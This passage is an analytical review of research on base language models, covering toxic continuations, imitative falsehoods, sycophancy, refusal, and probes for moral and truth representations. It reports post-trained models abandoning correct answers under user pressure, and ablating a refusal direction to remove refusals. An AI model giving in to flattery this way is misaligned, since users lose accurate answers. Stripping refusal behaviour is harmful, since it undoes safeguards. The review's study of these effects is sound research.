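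Such filtering errors affect the norms a model learns as well as fairness, because groups differ over which words are insulting and which are friendly. If a filter has removed much of a community's own writing, the model has to learn that community's norms largely from what outsiders say about it.

### Toxic continuations

Gehman and colleagues also measured how often models trained on web text produce toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from the replica of GPT-2's corpus, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. Five models trained only to predict text, the newest of which was GPT-3, then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each first half, and Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 50% of the non-toxic first halves and 87% of the toxic ones. The other models did so for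 between 44% and 60% of the non-toxic first halves.

These numbers sound worse than they are, because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count against a prompt. If every continuation has the same probability p of being toxic, then

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 2.7%. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the true average must be somewhat higher. GPT-2 writing from nothing at all was toxic at least once in 25 attempts with probability 0.33, which works out at about 1.6% per attempt.

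One of the models, CTRL, lets the user choose what kind of text it writes. In its Wikipedia setting, and without any other prompt, it was clearly less toxic than the others. Most of that difference disappeared when it had to continue the civil half-sentences. It produced something toxic for 44% of them, compared with 48% for GPT-2.

For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic. The harmless ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". After an opening quotation mark, a new speaker is likely to begin, and may be less polite than the author. This fits the idea that a base model predicts what characters would say, although the team found the pattern by reading the prompts and didn't test it.

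Attempts to reduce GPT-2's toxic output were only partly successful. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs lowered the share of civil prompts with a toxic continuation from 48% to 43%. Further pretraining on non-toxic documents lowered that share to 23%, but the retrained model still produced toxic text at least once for 59% of the toxic prompts. The extra training therefore made the model much less likely to produce toxic text but did not remove its capacity to do so.

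Mendu and colleagues ran a similar test on six base models from 2024, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. Their benchmark, HAVOC, consists of 10,376 openings from web pages, each cut at the point where a harmful continuation seemed most likely. The models wrote 200 tokens for each opening, and the researchers labelled the results with their GPT-4o prompt. The models continued 9.6% of the safe openings with harmful text, 12.3% of the safe and Topical openings combined, and 76% of the harmful openings. The rates were similar for all six models, with no sign that larger base models produce harmful text more or less often.

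The 76% is probably too high, because the team labelled each opening and its continuation together, so a harmful opening could earn the label even if the continuation was harmless. The labels are also sometimes odd. According to the opening of one printed example, only manufacturers had studied microwave ovens for years. The model adds that manufacturers aren't interested in examining the oven's negative effects on food and health, and the prompt labels this as harmful. The text may be poor science, but it is much less harmful than a guide to buying drugs.

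### Imitated falsehoods

Base models also repeat falsehoods that people often write. *TruthfulQA* (2021), the test of popular misconceptions that Andreas drew on, called these "imitative falsehoods". Large models of the time were much less truthful than people on this test when given no examples to follow, and the paper suggested that scaling up was unlikely to solve the problem. The training objective may explain this, because if most pages that raise a question give the same wrong answer, a better predictor will give that answer more reliably. Larger models may have learned more facts, but a question alone doesn't indicate whether to continue as a careful writer or a credulous one.

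Post-training seems to affect TruthfulQA scores more than scores on most other tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy changed by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA, but by only a few points on the other three sets. A change that large is easier to explain if post-training mostly affects which answer a model gives than if it teaches the model new facts.

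An imitated falsehood isn't necessarily deceptive, because the model may represent it as true. TruthfulQA can't detect this because it scores only the answers. A better test of deception would first establish what a model answers without social pressure, then check whether pressure changes the answer.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

A model is sycophantic if it gives up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one, or if it adopts the user's opinions. Many researchers blame preference tuning, since a model trained on human approval can learn to flatter. Studies conflict on whether base models are already sycophantic. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that training on human feedback neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's PaLM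 base models of 62 billion parameters and more, and it increased with both scale and instruction tuning. The same year a blogger, nostalgebraist, repeated one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues review this dispute and think the two sides were measuring different things. They tested 13 open models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each family included a base model and at least one model derived from it. They asked each question once by itself and once after a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability that the model gave to each option.

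They then separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far the claim moved it. The gap is the logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by that of the suggested one. The push is the amount by which the claim reduces the gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if

push ≥ gap

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and a suggested answer 0.2. The gap in log probability is log 3, or about 1.1, so a claim that shifts the gap by 1.5 towards the suggestion puts the suggested answer ahead. The post-trained model gives the two answers 0.98 and 0.01, a gap of about 4.6, and the same claim shifts it by 3. It still keeps its answer, so counting only changed answers would make it look less sycophantic than the base model, even though the claim moved it twice as far.

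This is close to what Yao and colleagues found in practice. Post-training made the typical gap between 2 and 20 times as large, so the released models changed their answers less often in this test. But a professor's claim already influenced the base models more than a claim by a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The team checked ten such comparisons in each of five pairs of base and released models on four data sets, and the direction of the difference was the same before and after post-training in 196 of the 200 cases.

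Much of the effect in base models came from mentioning an option at all, rather than from deference to anybody. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, moved models at least half as far as the professor's claim did. A claim from the unreliable stranger added almost nothing to this. A claim from the professor or the user's own opinion added about one unit on the logarithmic scale, compared with two to four units in the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Llama 3.1 hardly changed.

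It is debatable whether this should count as a vice in a base model. In ordinary text, a claim made before a question is often evidence about the answer, and an expert's claim is better evidence than an uninformed person's. A predictor that ignored such claims would have a higher loss.

The results were different when the objection came after the answer. The models answered in a chat format and were then told, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." One base model, OLMo-2, stopped answering with a letter at this point and was excluded. The other three mostly kept their correct answers, giving up at most 20% at every level of firmness, except for the answers that Qwen2.5 held least firmly. Every post-trained model gave up more than its base model did. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most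 firmly.

When the user named a wrong alternative in the second turn, the post-trained models adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. OLMo-2's post-trained versions switched on all of their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues describe this as compliance, since an update based on evidence should be smaller when the original answer was firmer. Of these results, this one from the post-trained models is the closest to deception, because the model states something it had just rated as very unlikely. Among the base models, Mistral resisted a named alternative on its firm answers, while Llama 3.1 accepted it about half the time regardless of firmness.

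The tendency to give in appears early in post-training. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest after instruction tuning, and preference tuning then reduced it. In OLMo-2, it grew at every stage. So preference tuning can't fully explain the tendency, even if it often strengthens it.

The distinction between push and gap may also explain why, in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, released models abandoned their answers on different items from their base models. A released model could inherit its base model's ranking of sources and still do this, because post-training changes how easily it abandons each answer. Neither study tests this explanation directly. Findings about base models also conflict. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers under a bare challenge about half the time.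 These models were smaller than the ones Yao and colleagues tested, and studies also differ in how they set up a conversation with a model not trained for it.

### Compliance and refusal

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that base models can carry out malicious requests. However, in an experiment described in the September 2024 LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too*, base models often declined such requests, even without safety training.

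One experiment gave three small base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) 100 harmful instructions, each formatted as a user's message to an assistant. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing everything.

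One obvious explanation is contamination. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted many conversations with AI assistants on the web, including refusals, and a base model trained on recent web text could have learned from them that assistants refuse. Developers may also have added such text on purpose. One commenter on the post quoted Qwen's documentation, which says the pretraining data for Qwen2, the next generation, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google's report on Gemma 2 says the company filtered the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely.

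LLaMA 1 is a test of this explanation, because the web text in its corpus dates from before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Another participant in the discussion tried Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a corpus from 2020, and it refused 13%. Assistant transcripts therefore can't be necessary for refusal. People declined requests in writing long before chatbots existed, and a model can learn from that writing that a polite helper refuses certain requests. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples in a henchman than in an assistant.

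But the older models refused differently. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, without the moral explanations that its chat version gave. Some were what the post calls incompetent refusals, in which the model claims it doesn't understand or can't help. Sentences like "Sorry, I don't know how to do that" are common on the internet and have nothing to do with ethics. The scoring counted phrases, so it didn't distinguish these refusals from principled ones.

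The experimenters computed a refusal direction from the models' average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction made the base models refuse more, including when it came from the chat version. Removing it almost eliminated refusal in the Qwen and Gemma base models, as it does in chat models, but did not have this effect in LLaMA 1's base model.

Transcripts and other assistant-like data may well explain why newer base models refuse in the style of a chatbot, using what looks like the same mechanism, but they don't explain why older base models refuse at all. The explanation of style is also uncertain, because LLaMA 1 was a weaker model as well as an older one, and the post doesn't separate the effect of its abilities from the effect of its older data. Qwen and Gemma give the inheritance reading some support, but what their chat versions inherited may already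 have come from another assistant.

### What sampling can establish

Sampling is a good way of showing that a model has a capacity, because a single example is enough. If a model produces a certain kind of output with probability p each time it receives a prompt, the chance of seeing that output at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even if a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt only 0.1% of the time, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Finding no harmful replies is much weaker evidence than finding one. If 1,000 attempts with one prompt produce nothing harmful, the true rate for that prompt could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful replies in a million uses. Another prompt might have produced a harmful reply on the first attempt.

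A propensity is an average over prompts. If a share w₁ of the prompts is of one kind, on which the model misbehaves at a rate r₁, and so on for the other kinds, then the overall rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

A model's overall rate of harmful output depends on its rate for each kind of opening and on the mix of openings, which the researcher chooses. Mendu and colleagues report an overall rate of 26.7% for HAVOC, with 76% for harmful openings and 12.3% for the rest, so about 23% of their openings must have been harmful. The same models would have scored 44% if half the openings had been harmful, and 13% if only one in a hundred had been.

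For an assistant, a natural way to weight prompts is by how often users send them, but a base model has no typical user. One could sample it without a prompt, as Gehman and colleagues did, but a perfect predictor would then reproduce the proportions of its training corpus, so the test would measure the corpus indirectly.

Another option is to put every request into the same dialogue format, as the refusal experiment did, but the rate then depends heavily on how the format describes the speakers. Pythia's 13% came from a bare exchange between a user and an assistant. When the experimenter added an introduction saying that the assistant gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", Pythia refused 100% of the harmful requests, although the introduction doesn't mention safety or harm. Presumably it made the speaker seem more like an assistant that declines such requests. But Pythia often wrote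 nonsense, and many of its refusals were due to incompetence, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of any aversion to harm.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute rates if both models receive the same prompts. One such comparison found that post-trained models change their answers more often than their base models after an objection that gives no reason. But a shared format can still suit one model better than the other. Base models have had little or no training on chat-formatted text, so when a base model keeps its answer after an objection, it may be resisting the objection or may not have recognised it as one.

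## Probing base models for moral distinctions

Researchers can test whether a base model distinguishes cruelty from kindness by giving it sentences about each and using a probe to check whether its activations differ. The model doesn't have to answer questions, so this method avoids chat formats that it may not recognise, but a probe reveals less about behaviour than sampled output does.

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021, journal version 2022), Schramowski and colleagues studied BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. They argued that BERT had absorbed human-like biases about what is right and wrong to do, and that these formed a "moral direction". They also thought this knowledge could help reduce risks such as toxic output from language models. BERT is small by current standards and, unlike later base models, doesn't write text from left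 to right, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

The one-axis reading requires such a direction, with wrong acts at one end and right acts at the other. Two research programmes from 2026 looked for moral directions in newer models and examined whether there is one or several.

### Moral foundations

Both programmes use Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns:

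- Care concerns suffering and cruelty.
- Fairness concerns justice and cheating.
- Loyalty concerns allegiance to a group and betrayal of it.
- Authority concerns respect for legitimate leaders and traditions.
- Sanctity concerns purity and disgust.

In Moral Foundations Theory, Care and Fairness are "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three are "binding" foundations because they hold communities together. Schein and Gray argue in their rival theory of dyadic morality that moral judgments largely reduce to perceived harm. A single moral direction in a model would fit dyadic morality better, while a separate direction for each foundation would seem to fit Moral Foundations Theory.

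### Foundation vectors in seven base models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi et al., 2026) compares seven base models with their post-trained versions. The models come from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have 7 to 70 billion parameters.

For each foundation, the team used about 200 one-sentence vignettes in which somebody does something wrong. In one Care vignette, for example, a girl laughs at a student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. GPT-5-mini wrote many of the vignettes in the style of a published set, and human raters judged the new ones about as wrong as the originals. A further category, for comparison, describes people who break a social convention without doing anything immoral. The team then computed a vector for each foundation in each layer:

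v_Care = (average activation on Care vignettes) − (average activation on convention vignettes)

The team scaled each vector to length 1 and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. The model read each post without its label, and the team projected the resulting activation onto the vector. If v_Care represents something about care, posts labelled Care should have larger projections than posts in a non-moral comparison group.

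This held for all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, but the differences were small. The team measured them by AUC, the probability that a random post about the foundation has a larger projection than a random comparison post. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. All 35 combinations exceeded 0.55, and the median across the base models ranged from 0.56 for Loyalty to 0.61 for Authority.

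These figures are also for the best layer in each case. In many other layers, the vector computed from vignettes pointed the wrong way, meaning that posts about a foundation had smaller projections onto it than comparison posts did. Averaged over the five foundations, this happened in 33% of layers in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 4% in the post-trained version. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 25% and 3%. The other model families differed much less between base and post-trained versions.

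Post-training changed the separation itself differently in each model. It made Care posts easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.35 standard deviations, and Sanctity posts easier to separate in Mistral 7B, by 0.25. In Qwen2.5 7B, all five foundations became harder to separate. The team made these comparisons at the base model's best layer. This favours the base model, so it may explain some of the decline in Qwen, but it can't explain the increases in Llama and Mistral.

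### Steering with the foundation vectors

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Yu and colleagues had the models rate statements from a moral questionnaire on a scale of 1 to 5. They added a multiple of a foundation vector at the last token of the prompt and calculated the average rating from the probabilities the models assigned to the five numbers. The steering strength, ρ, is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the layer's usual activation length. It ranged from −0.2 to 0.2.

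Ratings changed almost linearly with steering strength in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Positive steering raised the ratings for the foundation and negative steering lowered them. Both exceptions came from the post-trained version of Qwen3 30B. With similar scoring, this model scored only 26% on MMLU, a four-option general knowledge test where guessing would give 25%, so reading its answers from next-token probabilities probably didn't work.

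The result of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise among those that passed a linearity test. Small changes to a smooth system usually produce nearly linear responses, and a random vector would probably raise the score in some layers and lower it in others. A random vector might therefore often pass the same test in at least one layer. The size and specificity of the effect are better evidence.

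The change in a rating is roughly kρ, where k is the slope of the line. In Llama 3.1 8B, k was 0.41 for the base model and 1.42 for the post-trained one, so the strongest steering moved ratings by about 0.08 and 0.28 points on the five-point scale. In Mistral 7B, post-training raised k from 0.13 to 2.62, and the largest change in ratings rose from about 0.03 to 0.52 points. In the Qwen models, post-training reduced k by a factor of two to four. The effect of a foundation vector in a base model is thus a poor guide to the effect of the corresponding vector in an assistant. Steering at these strengths did little damage to general ability, as MMLU scores fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

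To see whether the effect extended beyond the questionnaire, the team steered from Authority towards Care and measured other values. According to moral psychology, this should increase the importance of benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and decrease that of tradition and conformity. The changes had the predicted sign in 76% of 84 cases, but these aren't independent tests, because some of the measures are averages that include others. Every change had the wrong sign in the Mistral base model and the predicted sign in all three Qwen2.5 base models. Answers to a question about political views moved in the expected direction in only 4 of the 14 models.

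It is also unclear whether v_Care runs from cruelty to kindness. The vector comes from vignettes about harmful acts, with vignettes about broken conventions subtracted, but adding it made models give more importance to care. The simplest explanation is that it represents care as a subject, which includes both cruelty and compassion. The sparse autoencoder features closest to the vectors suggest this too. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, Care features responded to both descriptions of atrocities and advice about kindness, and one feature labelled Authority responded to job titles such as "assistant professor". In the base model, features for Care included early childhood development and safety policy.

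If that explanation is right, steering a story towards Care might produce more cruelty as well as more compassion. The questionnaire can't detect this because the model only gives ratings. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't comprehensively measure side effects on refusal, bias or toxicity.

### When moral distinctions appear in pretraining

Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure emerges from next-token prediction on web text alone and that post-training only rewires it. But they tested ordinary base releases, which may have been trained on instruction data. Checkpoints from early in pretraining are better evidence because they come before any midtraining.

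Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, examined 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps (about 76 billion tokens) of OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. One probe distinguished sentences with a morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy, averaged across the model's layers, was 76% at step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and later levelled off at 96%.

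A probe could do this by detecting words like "betrayed". A classifier given only the words present in each sentence, without the model, scored 86%. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 pairs of sentences whose moral meaning depends more on context. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf of bread to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. The word-only classifier scored 63% on these pairs. The probe reached 70% at about step 5,000 (between 4,000 and 7,000, depending on how the pairs were split into training and test sets) and levelled off at 77%.

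The order in which these abilities appeared isn't strong evidence that the model learns moral words before moral combinations, because Reblitz-Richardson also tested sentiment and syntax, and all four tasks became decodable in order of their difficulty for the word-only classifier. A better test was to train the probe on three kinds of sentence pair and apply it to a fourth. For instance, a probe trained on pairs about motives, recipients and consequences was tested on pairs in which a judge frees an innocent or a guilty prisoner. In the finished model, the probe's accuracy on the held-out kind averaged 85%, compared with 60% for the word-only classifier. Across the early checkpoints, the probe's accuracy rose from 55% before the model was trained to 70% by step 3,000 and about 82% by step 9,000.

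So the probe used more than the identity of particular words. But the comparison with the word-only classifier is somewhat unfair, because that classifier has no information about which unfamiliar words resemble familiar ones. "Protect", "safe" and "welcome" are pleasant words, while "humiliate", "hurt" and "unwelcome" are unpleasant. A probe that had learned this difference could transfer from one kind of pair to another without combining words. Pleasantness doesn't explain the bread example, where the better recipient is hungry rather than wealthy, and accuracy was at least 80% on each of the four kinds. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses fixed word vectors, which represent similarities between words but ignore context, would show how much of the result requires combining words.

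Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise in the activations makes a probe fail, which can distinguish models whose probes are equally accurate. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the model's step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on Darwin, and one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three, but the copy trained on moral statements tolerated the least noise. After correction for the overall size of the activations, the difference between this copy and the one trained on fables was only just distinguishable from zero. The copy trained on fables had no clear advantage over the one trained on Darwin either, so the experiment offers little support for the idea that explicitly moral text is needed to strengthen these representations.

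### One shared component and several directions

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, adding liberty to the usual five. Each probe separates moral sentences from neutral ones along one direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If all six probes detected "something moral" in the same way, the cosines between their directions would be near 1.

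In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Six non-moral concepts, including tense, sentiment and grammaticality, gave an average of 0.013 when tested in the same way. The moral directions therefore have something in common that the non-moral ones lack. For k directions of length 1 with an average cosine of c̄ and roughly equal angles, the share of their variation that lies along one common axis is about

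[1 + (k − 1)c̄] / k

With k = 6 and c̄ = 0.26, this is 38%, compared with 17% for six perpendicular directions, so most of the variation is specific to particular foundations. Average cosines were similar in a larger, 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and in a mixture-of-experts model from the same institute, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The choice of neutral sentences can greatly affect the cosine between two concept vectors. If a and b are the average activations for two unrelated concepts, c is the average for a set of neutral sentences, and all three vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, then a − c and b − c have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract c. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53. The main experiment avoided this by matching each moral sentence with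 its own neutral one. Yu and colleagues subtract the same average for broken conventions from all five of their foundation averages, so the five resulting vectors may partly detect the same thing.

Each foundation had only 32 pairs of sentences for training and 8 for testing, while a probe on the smaller model has 2,049 parameters. All six probes reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, but a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. Choosing the best of 16 layers also inflates the result. In the checkpoint study, the best layer for each foundation scored between 62.5% and 75% before the model had learned anything. Yu and colleagues also reported the best layer for each combination, but had many more test items.

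A direction also depends heavily on the sentences used to find it. Reblitz-Richardson computed foundation directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 published vignettes and compared them with directions from the main data set. The two Care directions had a cosine of 0.19 and the two Authority directions 0.07. Even directions for different foundations within the main data set were more alike, with an average cosine of 0.41 under the same method. Much of the disagreement may be noise, since there were only five vignettes per foundation, but it is too early to call either Care direction the model's representation of care.

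The common component may not be specifically moral either. Betrayal and cruelty are upsetting as well as wrong, and only one of the non-moral concepts used for comparison, sentiment, is clearly about feeling. Six kinds of emotional but morally neutral sentences would be a better comparison, and Reblitz-Richardson says such a test has yet to be done.

Another experiment used 300 dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse breaks a rule to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the two foundations in conflict accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. The rest might represent the conflict itself, as Reblitz-Richardson suggests, or the dilemmas' more story-like style.

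### Agreement with moral psychology

The two programmes draw different conclusions about how closely models match human morality, although much of their evidence agrees.

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Do the foundations have different directions? | Yes, in all seven base models | Yes, with a shared component |
| Do they form individualizing and binding groups? | No | No evidence, but the test was too small to find any |
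| Loyalty and Authority | Very close together in all 14 models | The closest pair in the layer shown in most detail |
| Care and Sanctity | Both mostly separate from the other foundations, and from each other | In the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers |
| Conclusion | Models support the theory of several foundations over a single axis of harm | The arrangement reflects statistics of the training text |

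Yu and colleagues describe the models' moral concepts as "isomorphic to human judgment", meaning the two have the same structure. Their appendix makes this hard to accept, because in 12 of the 14 models Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care, although the theory puts Fairness and Care in the same group. They explain there that such patterns probably come from pretraining and post-training and shouldn't count as a direct test of the theory. They also cite evidence that the theory's two groups don't appear consistently in surveys of people from different cultures, so a model could fail to reproduce them and still resemble some human populations.

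Reblitz-Richardson's negative result is also weak. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the predicted division fitted best, the p-value would be 0.10. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the predicted division never ranked above fourth of the ten.

A more basic problem with treating separate directions as evidence against a single axis of harm is that articles about disobedience and articles about contamination use different vocabulary. A model that predicts text will represent that difference however it handles moral judgments. Dyadic morality is a theory about why people judge acts to be wrong, and it allows that people and models can tell these subjects apart. The foundations also weren't the main way OLMo-2 7B organised moral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the sentences by their activations, without using the foundation labels,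 the groups barely matched the foundations. The best agreement score was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe may succeed by learning the moral distinction from its training labels, even if the model's activations encode little more than which words the model read. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. A researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If the probe scores 95% on moral labels and 90% on random ones, most of its success could come from memorisation. A score of 55% on the random labels would instead mean that the activations make the moral distinction much easier to learn than an arbitrary one.

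However, a control task can't show that the distinction goes beyond word associations. A model may have learned from its training text that "betrayed" often appears near "wicked" and "shame", and a probe that reads this association will easily beat its control. Testing on unfamiliar words and constructions, as Reblitz-Richardson did, is more informative. The same caution applies to toxicity probes, which can often rely on many obvious words.

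A probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this in OLMo-3 7B by changing activations in different layers and measuring the effect on the model's output. The effect was largest in the first layer, while the probe worked best around the middle of the network. The model may store moral information in one place and use it in another, but Reblitz-Richardson describes the result as exploratory because the experiment had no control for effects unrelated to morality. A change in the first layer also affects every later layer, so its large effect is not surprising.

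Steering tests use more directly, but adding a vector shows only that the later layers can respond to it. The unsteered model may reach its usual answers by another route. To find out, a researcher can remove whatever part of an activation lies along the direction v, where v has length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If removing a moral direction from a model's activations makes its ordinary moral judgments fail while its other abilities survive, the model was probably relying on that direction. *Base LLMs refuse too* ran a similar experiment with the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues added and subtracted fixed amounts of the foundation vectors, which is a less decisive test.

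Representing moral distinctions doesn't show that a model endorses a moral view, because it needs the same distinctions to predict Harker as to predict the narrator who condemns him. Steering doesn't settle which attitude, if any, belongs to the model, since a vector that makes it rate compassion more highly may have changed the kind of speaker it is predicting. Yu and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Simmons found that models adapted their moral justifications to the political identity given in the prompt. A questionnaire given under one prompt therefore measures the opinions of whichever speaker that prompt suggests.

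## Probing base models for truth, falsehood and deception

A probe for truth has the same problem as a moral questionnaire, because what it finds may belong to the model or to the speaker the model is predicting. Take Harker's sentence to the villagers, "The well is clean." A probe that responds to it might be detecting that the sentence is true, that people commonly believe it, that the current speaker would assert it, or that the speaker intends to mislead. Small changes to the story separate the four:

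| Speaker | Is "The well is clean" true? | Do the villagers believe it? | Would the speaker say it? | Does the speaker intend to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harker, who has poisoned the well | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A villager who trusts Harker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An honest doctor who has tested the water | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harker, whose bottle of poison held only water | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

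Many probes are trained on simple sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false versions of it. The true sentence is also the one that most people believe and that an honest speaker would say, so a probe can score perfectly without detecting truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

The early work on truth probes used models from 2023 or before and is now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use its methods. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Is the well clean? Yes" and "Is the well clean? No". They subtract the average activation for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same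 for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word. The probe then gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the probe for assigning 0.5 to both answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a loss of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 produce a loss of 0.25.

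Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also produce a loss of 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored their probes using whichever labelling was more accurate. A more serious problem is that Harker's assertions are just as consistent as the truth. He would say that the well is clean and deny that it isn't, so a probe for what Harker would say could have an equally low loss.

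CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages exclude one model that had trained on most of the test data sets. Of the six models tested, only GPT-J was a base model that writes from left to right. CCS did poorly on it, with 61.7% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. A labelled probe reached 78.1%, so GPT-J contained the information but CCS mostly missed it. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, also noted the poor results on left-to-right models and found ways to improve them.

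Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned to answer questions, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. But most of the models were unaffected, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may only have confused UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues didn't test CCS on a model that was lying.

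An early LessWrong post, *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, objected that CCS might find features that are merely "truth-like", meaning that they have this limited kind of consistency. Burns replied by email that in practice the method seemed to work and didn't seem to find stranger features. That reply satisfied the post's author, but it is weak for GPT-J. Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which needn't be knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepted that CCS had implicitly assumed the most prominent feature was knowledge, and tried to repair the method by changing how it normalises activations.

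### Truth directions in base models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 using labelled statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. These were evidently base models, because the paper omits the "chat" suffix of the post-trained versions. Marks and Tegmark's simplest probe again uses a difference of averages, with the direction θ running from the average false statement to the average true one.

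Levinstein and Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that an earlier supervised probe failed on sentences containing "not". A probe trained on "Paris is in France" may be detecting the association between Paris and France, which would lead it to label "Paris is not in France" as true. Marks and Tegmark responded by training probes on statements together with their negations, so that this association no longer predicts the label. This made the probes more accurate on other negated statements.

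They also checked whether the probes were detecting likely text rather than truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model considers "France" the most probable country, which would make the sentence false. On some data sets of this kind, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones. Larger models had more general truth directions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction for both.

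To test whether the model uses the direction, they gave it a statement about a Spanish word followed by "This statement is:" and added θ to the activations at the end of the statement. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

E = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

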